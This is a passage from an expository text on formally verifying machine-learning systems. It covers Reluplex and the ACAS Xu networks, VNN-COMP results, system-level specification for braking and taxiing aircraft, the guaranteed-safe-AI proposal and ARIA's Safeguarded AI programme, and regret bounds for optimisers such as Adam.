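This proves robustness without splitting any neuron into cases. In a deep network, the gaps between the neurons and their linear bounds build up from layer to layer, so the final bound may again be too loose. Many tools therefore compute linear bounds first and split a neuron only where the bounds are inconclusive. This combination is a form of branch and bound.

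Verification researchers call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it never rejects a correct program. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, and its bound of −0.2 is a false alarm.

### Exact search with a constraint solver

A constraint solver instead searches for a counterexample. In the toy network, it would look for values of x₁ and x₂ between 0.4 and 1 that make y at most 0.5. If no such values exist, the network is robust.

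All the conditions in this search are linear except the ReLUs. Once the solver fixes each ReLU as active (its output equals its input) or inactive (its output is 0), an ordinary linear-programming method can solve the resulting problem. But n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It lets the input and output of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other neurons, which often fixes them as active or inactive. In the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough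 to avoid splitting the rest.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Those networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, so a solver that tried every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

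A network takes five numbers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft keep its course, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Separate networks cover different previous advisories and different times until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. If

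1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

then

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the five scores

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, and θ is the direction to the intruder, in radians from the aircraft's heading. ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, and a value near π means the two are flying in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second. The solver looks for a violation, which is an input in this region at which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory.

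Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks tested in a total of 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. Other properties took far longer. The first property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Solving time also rose steeply with the size of the region. At one input, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and in 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1.

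### Current tools

Verification is much faster now. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, on cloud computers of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

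The ACAS Xu properties are now a routine test. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor, took about two seconds on many of them. Across the main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without any splits. It found almost as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 544 proofs, although it also ran without a graphics processor. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

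The winner's results on six sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
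| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but it is built from simple operations, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because their attention layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. Their designers had already reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the designers of some problem sets removed the problems that simple methods could solve.

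Most of the image problems are about local robustness, but the competition also includes other properties. Some networks estimate where a record lies in a database, and the tools must bound the error. Others predict how long an aircraft part will last, and the prediction must change in the right direction as the sensor readings change. A new version of the competition's specification language also allows properties that relate two networks, or two runs of one network.

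How engineers train a network affects how easy it is to verify, so training and verification are not fully separate in practice. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be provably robust. One classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 at each pixel alters the correct answer. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

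### Errors in the verifiers

The tools are themselves unverified software. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Most of these incorrect answers came from one early prototype, because a bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. α,β-CROWN gave only one. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, and they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

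On the set of vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The set's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Its result could be a real advance, but the competition is not enough to establish that.

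Rounding is another source of error, as it is for proofs about learning code. An input very close to the boundary of a property can satisfy it in exact arithmetic but violate it in the network's floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, so it could not guarantee soundness. The organisers' long-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, as they trust the small kernel in Lean.

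### The distance to large language models

The competition results on text are for networks much smaller than a chatbot. In the sentence-classifier problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One such classifier detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof that it does would not cover the language model. A new wording could also fall outside the box, and some points in the box don't correspond to any sentence.

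*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the language model itself by examining whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next word when the numbers that represent its input text change slightly. The method relies on an estimated error bound, which the researchers multiply by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling and deliberate attacks revealed some false certificates. A factor of 2 eliminated them in the cases tested, but at a radius of 0.002 it lowered the success rate from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by testing, the certificates are weaker than proofs.

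The largest current models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, found that scaling to large, complex models was a persistent problem, and listed language models among the topics for future research. Even a much faster verifier would not settle which properties to prove. A proof that the next word stays the same under tiny numerical changes gives very little information about whether an answer is true or harmless.

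### What the properties leave out

The same difficulty affects smaller networks, and it is the main objection to verifying trained models. A proof covers only what someone could write down about inputs and outputs. The third ACAS Xu property, for example, covers about one forty-millionth of the volume of the input range that Katz and colleagues used for their widest property, if we take 1,200 feet per second as the top speed. In that region, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to prevent it. The property rules out an absurd advisory, but showing whether the advisories keep aircraft apart requires analysing the closed loop.

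People can also specify the wrong property. The second ACAS Xu property states that the "clear of conflict" advisory must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

Defenders of this approach can reply that proving a partial property still rules out a specific failure. Before Katz and colleagues' work, developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, whereas Reluplex covered every input in the input regions it checked. It also found an input at which one network, after a "weak left" advisory and at a large vertical separation, disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the developers planned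 to correct it by retraining. Repeating the proofs for a retrained network now takes seconds or minutes instead of days.

Conventional software verification relies on partial properties too. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, an analyser that proves that aircraft programs of up to a few million lines have no run-time errors, such as invalid memory accesses. Such a proof does not show that the program flies the aircraft well, but engineers still use it because it rules out a class of failures.

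This reply is convincing for ACAS Xu, where each input is a physical quantity and an engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a few inequalities. It is weaker for cameras, because local robustness covers only tiny changes to photographs already collected, and a new photograph of a pedestrian in a dark coat will not be within a few brightness levels of any of them.

Some researchers use another neural network to describe larger sets of images. One set of competition problems uses a generator that produces road images from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network estimates that distance from the image, and the verification tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. This property is much closer to what a braking system needs, but the proof covers only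 images that the generator can produce, so it may not apply to real images from a wet road at night.

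## The case for specifying the whole system first

Nobody can define an obstacle in pixels, so Seshia and colleagues suggest that "perhaps we should change the problem". They think a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary. They propose that engineers first specify the whole vehicle, or at least a part of it that they can describe exactly, and then work out from that specification what the detector must do.

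The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, and this requirement would be the same if the car used a laser scanner instead of a neural network. Seshia and colleagues accept that a specification of the detector is useful for testing, but they think an approximate one would be enough.

That requirement is not enough. A parked car never hits anything, and neither does a car that never moves because its detector reports an obstacle in every image. The designers also have to require that the car gets somewhere and doesn't brake without cause. These requirements are also about the vehicle's behaviour.

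### From the car's requirement to the detector's

The braking car from the earlier example shows how the derivation works. With its half-second reaction and dry-road braking of 8 metres per second every second, it stops from a speed of v metres per second in

v/2 + v²/16 metres

Suppose the car also has a radar that triggers the brakes whenever an obstacle is 30 metres away, whatever the camera's detector outputs. At 15 metres per second the car stops in about 22 metres, so the radar is enough even if the detector misses every obstacle. At 20 metres per second the car needs 35 metres, so the radar triggers too late. The stopping distance equals the radar's 30 metres at about 18.3 metres per second.

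When the car's speed v exceeds 18.3 metres per second, the detector must therefore report every stationary obstacle before the distance to it falls to v/2 + v²/16 metres. At 20 metres per second that distance is 35 metres, so missing a pedestrian at 60 metres is harmless if the detector reports the same pedestrian at 50. At 10 metres per second, no missed obstacle matters. Engineers can use this calculation to decide which images to examine.

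### The automatic emergency braking study

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) applied this idea to a more detailed simulated car in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They used falsification, which searches for a run of the system that violates its specification. Falsification can find a collision but cannot prove that none is possible, and the researchers say that a proof cannot be expected for systems this complex.

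The car's radars have a range of 30 metres. Beyond that, it relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies the images. When the network detects an obstacle, the system enters a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver does nothing, the system brakes by itself, and if a crash has become unavoidable, it brakes fully to reduce the damage.

#### The property

The researchers wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

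G ¬(dist(t) ≤ 0)

G means "at every time" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that the distance to the obstacle never falls to zero. The logic can also express deadlines, such as requiring the brakes to come on within half a second of a warning.

A formula in this logic is true or false for each simulated run, and it also has a numerical value, called its robustness. This is different from a network's robustness to small changes in its input. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. For the braking property, the value is in effect the smallest distance the car leaves. A search program can look for collisions by changing the inputs to lower this value, which is much faster than trying inputs at random.

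#### Two imaginary detectors

A run depends on the initial speed (up to 40 miles per hour), the initial distance (up to 60 metres) and what the camera sees. The camera's pictures have 1,000 × 600 pixels in three colours, so the number of possible pictures has more than four million digits. Dreossi and colleagues therefore began by removing the pictures from the problem, replacing the neural network with two imaginary detectors, one always right and one always wrong.

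With either of these, a run depends only on speed and distance, and a simulator can map which starting conditions end in a collision. Let U⁺ be the conditions from which the car stays safe with the always-right detector, and U⁻ those from which it stays safe with the always-wrong one. The researchers call the difference the region of uncertainty:

U⁺ \ U⁻

The region of uncertainty contains the starting conditions that are safe if the detector works and unsafe if it fails. If the car crashes even with perfect detection, improving the network won't help, and the designers need better brakes or a lower speed limit. The network's errors appear not to matter where the car is safe even with a detector that is always wrong. The whole region lies beyond 30 metres because the car uses its network only at those distances.

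#### The search for errors that matter

The researchers then needed pictures that corresponded to the region. They placed a car on a desert road background and varied three numbers: the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness of the picture. Each number ran from 0 to 1, so the search covered a cube instead of the space of all pictures. They chose 1,000 points spread evenly through the cube, produced the picture for each and ran it through two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They interpolated between the results to get a rough map of where each network failed to recognize the car. On 300 further pictures, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results about 9% of the time and from Inception-v3's about 17%.

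The map showed that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but to miss cars in the middle of the road. The researchers suspected that it had seen too few such pictures in training. They then ran the full simulation with dim pictures from the region of uncertainty:

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Other car's position | Robustness value | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle | −24.60 | yes |
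| 27 | 45 | middle | −23.86 | yes |
| 27 | 45 | right | 9.09 | no |
| 31 | 56 | middle | −24.38 | yes |
| 31 | 56 | left | 12.41 | no |

Moving the other car out of the middle of the road prevented the collision, even though speed and distance were unchanged. Some errors within the region of uncertainty were also harmless. For example, the simulated car stopped in time when it started at 28 miles per hour from 50 metres away.

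Inception-v3 performed better overall, but the search found a picture that it misclassified among many that it got right. In that picture the other car was less than 5 metres away. At this distance the braking system ignores the network and uses the radars, so the error had no effect. An engineer who studied the network alone would probably have ranked missing a car that close among its worst faults.

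In another simulator, the researchers trained a small network on 1,000 road images to recognise cows. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They then varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of images that the network misclassified. The car hit the cow in most of the simulations that used these images. The accuracy figure did not show which images the network would misclassify or whether those errors would cause a collision.

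Both experiments are small. AlexNet and Inception-v3 were trained on a general collection of photographs, so their failures are weak evidence about networks built for cars. The test pictures were composites with one background. But the experiments support the method's main claim, that "not all misclassifications are made equal" (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, 2018).

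#### What a proof would need

The same paper describes how the procedure could produce a proof. A verifier would replace the simulator, and an exhaustive analysis would replace the sampling. If no error in the region of uncertainty led to a collision, the specification would hold.

This argument has a gap, because the always-wrong detector is not necessarily the most dangerous one. Suppose the controller treats an obstacle that appears and then disappears as a false alarm, and ignores the radar for the next second. A detector that is right once and then wrong could cause a crash that the always-wrong detector would not, because the always-wrong detector never raises the alarm. The starting conditions for this crash would lie outside the region of uncertainty, where nobody would search. A proof therefore also has to show that no mixture of right and wrong answers is worse than constant failure,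 or the pessimistic analysis has to allow every possible sequence of answers.

### The assume-guarantee rule

To turn requirements on components into a theorem about the system, engineers use assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states that a component guarantees one property whenever its inputs satisfy another. A common notation is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨B⟩

which means that component M guarantees B whenever its surroundings satisfy A. For two components, the rule is

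if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨A and B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩, then ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨C⟩

where M₁ ∥ M₂ stands for the two components running together. In the braking car, M₁ is the detector and M₂ is the rest of the vehicle. A is the assumption that the road is dry, the car travels at 20 metres per second and a stationary obstacle comes into view at least 45 metres ahead. B is the guarantee that the detector reports the obstacle while it is still more than 35 metres away. C is the requirement that the car never touches it. The braking calculation proves the contract for the vehicle. If someone could also prove the contract for the detector, the rule would give the system's requirement, and the engineers would never have to analyse the two components together.

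This form of the rule requires the detector's guarantee to depend only on A. In a closed loop, the guarantee may also depend on the vehicle's behavior, because hard braking tilts the camera. Engineers can handle this mutual dependence if each component's guarantee at one moment relies only on the other's guarantee at earlier moments, but the proof is harder to get right, and verified components can still fail when they interact.

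The larger difficulty with a learned detector is its own contract, because B refers to an obstacle and the detector receives only pixels. Deriving the requirement from the vehicle has narrowed it to certain speeds and distances, but nobody can prove it for every possible image within that range. Seshia and colleagues acknowledged that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for systems with learned parts.

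### TaxiNet

If nobody can prove that a perception network is right, engineers can measure how often it is wrong and calculate how those errors affect the system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The method divides the work in the same way as the assume-guarantee rule, with a table of measured probabilities in place of the detector's guarantee, though the paper doesn't present it as an application of that rule.

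The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it would leave the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, because beyond that it would be hard to manoeuvre. Both requirements are about the aircraft, so they can be stated without referring to the pictures.

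#### The table that replaces the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five bands and the headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its answers. For the heading, the proportions were:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
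| Left (2,101 pictures) | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right (1,972 pictures) | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

TaxiNet recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one, possibly because of where the camera sits. A similar table covers position. For example, when the aircraft is on the centre line, the network classifies its position correctly with probability 0.842.

The two tables replace the camera and the network. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability of reaching a forbidden state within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The time doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has or how detailed the pictures are,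 because neither appears in the model.

#### The first few decisions

The early steps are simple enough to work out from the published probabilities. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, so it should continue straight. The controller turns right if the network places the aircraft on the line but pointing left, or to the left of the line and not pointing right:

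0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 ≈ 0.266

The controller turns left with probability 0.121 and correctly goes straight with probability 0.614. After an unnecessary right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right. At its next decision, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes the heading past its limit. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance of breaking the heading limit within two decisions, almost all of it from these two mistaken right turns. Within three decisions, it has about a 2.6% chance of breaking one of the two limits.

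In the model, failure is certain over a long enough run, because an unlucky series of estimates is possible from every state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate probabilities for a fixed number of steps. Their figures describe the model rather than any real aircraft, since a single unnecessary turn in the model moves the aircraft into the next band.

#### A check at run time

The researchers also tested a guard, a set of rules about the activity of neurons inside TaxiNet that predict when its estimate will be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failed checks in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and the network was more accurate on these. It put the heading in the right class 76% of the time, up from 70%. With the probabilities for these pictures, the chance of breaking a limit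 within three decisions falls from 2.6% to about 1.2%. Improving the network's accuracy by a few percentage points roughly halved the early risk because a failure requires several errors in a row.

In the model, the guard has a very small chance of stopping the aircraft. If each picture fails the check with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that each picture fails independently of the others. If low sun spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next one too.

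#### The assumption behind the probabilities

All these numbers come from samples. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 pictures, but a true error rate of 0.14% could produce the same result. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the probability that the aircraft breaks a limit. This was much slower, and they could not get past four steps in two hours of computing.

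Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a sample, but not for a sample taken under the wrong conditions. The analysis assumes that the 11,108 pictures are representative and that conditions on the taxiway don't change. The researchers state both assumptions and call relaxing them an important task for future work.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes them a little. It divides the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark and builds a separate table of probabilities for each group. The earlier analysis pooled all the pictures, which in effect let the light change at random between one decision and the next, whereas a real taxiway stays dark for a while.

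Suppose a network errs on 1% of bright pictures and 19% of dark ones, and half of all journeys take place in the dark. Its pooled error rate is 10%, which implies a 0.1% chance of three errors in a row. In the dark the true chance is 0.19³, or about 0.69%, and averaged over all journeys it is about 0.34%, more than three times the pooled estimate. Separate tables for light and dark correct this estimate. Rain, snow and a dirty lens would each need their own pictures, and someone would have to identify those conditions first.

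### The environment model

Specifying the whole system moves the difficulty from the detector to the environment model. The braking proof assumes a certain level of grip, and the TaxiNet analysis assumes a certain mix of images.

In conventional verification, engineers often handle an unknown environment by letting it do anything within broad limits, including things that would never happen, and proving that the system still behaves correctly. Seshia and colleagues explain why this works badly for a car in city traffic. If other drivers may do anything physically possible, one of them can always cause a crash, so the verifier reports many failures that would never occur in practice. Seshia and colleagues add that it may be impossible even to list all the variables the model should include. A narrower model avoids the false alarms, but real traffic may not fit it.

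They propose that the system check the proof's assumptions as it runs. While designing the car, engineers would look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the car's sensors can monitor. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but a stronger one may be preferable if it is easier to monitor.

In the braking example, suppose the wheels can measure the road's grip and detect that it is wet, which halves the braking to 4 metres per second every second. The car now needs v/2 + v²/8 metres to stop. With a detector that reports obstacles at 45 metres, it is safe below about 17 metres per second. If it slows to that speed as soon as it detects the wet surface, the proof applies again. The designers no longer have to assume a dry road, only that the car detects a wet one in time. This is a much better assumption, but it fails if there is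 a patch of ice just ahead of an obstacle. Seshia and colleagues reported extracting such assumptions automatically in simple cases, and said that practical use needed more research.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach applies it to advanced AI in general. David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, Seshia among them, set it out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts:

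- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

These correspond to E, Φ and the verifier in Seshia's formulation, but the environment now covers every part of the world the AI system can affect. The guarantee may also be probabilistic. For example, a specification could limit the chance of serious harm compared with doing nothing.

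The proof need not come from a trusted source. An AI system could propose an action together with a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For the braking car, one such certificate is the quantity

h = d − v²/16

where d is the distance to the obstacle. While the car brakes by 8 metres per second every second, d falls at a rate of v, and so does v²/16, which means that h stays constant. In the earlier dry-road case, d = 35 and v = 20 when the brakes bite, so h = 10. Since d can never be less than h, the car stops with at least 10 metres to spare. Finding the formula takes some thought, but checking it takes one line of calculus. An untrusted AI system could search for certificates of this kind for a power grid, and a small, trusted program could check them. Proponents call a program that lets through only outputs with a valid certificate a gatekeeper.

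The certificate also shows what the proof takes from the world model. The 16 in the formula comes from the grip of a dry road. The formula is false on ice, but the checking program would still accept it.

#### Objections to the world model

Critics have focused on this dependence. They object mainly that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no one has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or for a street full of people. Engineers model how likely a bridge is to fail, but they treat the results as estimates and check them against experience. Makers of self-driving cars have had strong financial reasons to prove that their cars will not crash, but no car comes with such a proof.

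The critics also point out that a perfect model would not be enough, because it predicts from a starting state that someone has to measure. Predicting what a new virus would do to a particular person would require detailed data about that person's body as well as the laws of biology. For many of the dangers that worry AI researchers most, such as disinformation, the critics doubt that anyone could say which part of the world to measure. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they pass it on.

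Faster theorem proving doesn't answer either objection, because the hard parts are building the model and collecting the data. Critics accept that AI will help find proofs, but they expect much less help with these parts until AI systems are far more capable than human experts, which might be too late for a safety method.

These objections apply an argument that Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made in 1985. He argued that proving a program correct shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. People write both in terms of a model that leaves out most of the world. No proof can show that the model fits the world, because a proof relates formal descriptions and the world is not a description. Smith's example was an American early-warning station in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up the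 rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm, because the model did not include the moon.

#### Replies

Defenders of the proposal answer that critics have chosen tasks it does not require. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a simulation of the human body, but proving that a DNA synthesiser will never produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens requires only a model of the machine and its software. This narrower specification would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, but it would block an obvious route to a weapon. Defenders make the same argument for proving that no one can log into a computer without the right credentials.

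This reply is persuasive but limited. The narrow guarantees cover devices that people design and whose inputs they can control, but not the open-ended effects of a capable AI system on society, where a world model would be needed most.

Another reply is that a world model need not be exact if it includes its own margin of error. The braking proof holds for every road with at least the assumed grip, so the engineers don't need to know the exact figure. In general, a proof about a range of possible worlds applies to the real world as long as the real world is within that range. Smith's argument still applies, because only measurement can show that the real world is within the range, but this is also true of the load tables that engineers use to design bridges. The disagreement is then about whether, in practice, a range wide enough to contain the real world is also narrow enough to prove anything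 useful. It can be for the grip of a road, but Seshia and colleagues had already found that a very wide range for the behaviour of other drivers produces too many false alarms, and nobody has shown how to choose a range for a whole society.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public attempt to put the proposal into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme when it began in 2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

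The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems had improved so quickly that it had become more productive to extend the programme's tools than to build specialised AI systems to use them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, he is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has succeeded him as director.

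Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, that ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the tools, which should let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. ARIA also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient by improving the software and infrastructure that people depend on. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027. In the summer of 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals, but expected to fund only a few projects that way.

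Ammann explains the choice of cybersecurity by its urgency and good prospects for progress, but the choice also fits the critics' argument. A program is already a formal object, and its environment is largely other software, so the model can be close to exact. The real-world success that Ammann cites is also in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, researchers put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew. The verified components then withstood a sustained attempt by professional attackers to break in. The attack tested the environment model as well as the software, because the attackers could use anything the model had left out. But the proofs covered the software and did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air.

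Ammann's plans also address the weaknesses that critics identified. The world models are to represent uncertainty that people can express as probabilities as well as uncertainty that they cannot. During operation, monitors would check whether observations still agree with the model, and a simpler backup controller could take over when they do not. She also acknowledges that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them.

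As AI agents produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine these, such as by finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Such a tool might have prompted the designers of the Greenland radar to consider the moon. Ammann says it is still an open question how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

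## The case for proving properties of the training process

Proofs about a trained model or a whole system start after training, and engineers have to redo at least part of them whenever they retrain. Some researchers would rather prove theorems about training itself. Such a theorem can cover every model that a training procedure will produce. It can also show that training will arrive at a good model, which proofs of the learning code, such as Certigrad's, do not.

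On this view, people can specify what training should achieve. It should bring the loss close to its lowest possible value (convergence), and the trained model should do about as well on new examples as on the training examples (generalisation). The result also should not depend much on a few examples that someone may have tampered with. Each requirement has an exact mathematical form, at least for training that ends before the system goes into use, and mathematicians have proved theorems about each. These theorems are useful only if real training meets their assumptions.

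### Convergence as a limit on regret

An optimiser usually sees one batch of data at a time, so theorists often give each batch its own loss function. At step t the optimiser chooses a parameter xₜ and then receives the loss fₜ(xₜ) and its gradient gₜ. Its regret after T steps is

R_T = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

where both sums run from 1 to T. This is the extra loss compared with the best single parameter anyone could have chosen in hindsight. A typical convergence theorem states that the average regret, R_T/T, approaches zero as training goes on.

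For gradient descent on convex losses the proof is short. Suppose there is one parameter, which must stay within a fixed range. Let x\* be the best choice and ηₜ the learning rate at step t. Every step satisfies

(xₜ₊₁ − x\*)² ≤ (xₜ − x\*)² − 2ηₜgₜ(xₜ − x\*) + ηₜ²gₜ²

By convexity, the extra loss at step t is at most gₜ(xₜ − x\*). Solving the inequality for this quantity and adding up the steps gives

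R_T ≤ ½ Σ (1/ηₜ − 1/ηₜ₋₁)(xₜ − x\*)² + ½ Σ ηₜgₜ²

with 1/η₀ counted as zero. If the learning rate never rises, no bracket in the first sum is negative. We can then replace every squared distance by the largest possible one, D², and the brackets add up to 1/η_T. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t and gradients of limited size, both sums grow no faster than √T, so the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

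### The faulty proof for Adam

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, is the most popular optimiser for neural networks. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, count nearly 250,000 citations of the original paper and list GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models whose developers used Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

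mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜmₜ/√vₜ

The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly the influence of old gradients on the averages decays. Dividing by √vₜ gives each parameter its own learning rate, αₜ/√vₜ, which is small where recent gradients have been large.

Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam's average regret approaches zero on convex losses. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the error. The proof assumed that the quantity

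√vₜ₊₁/αₜ₊₁ − √vₜ/αₜ

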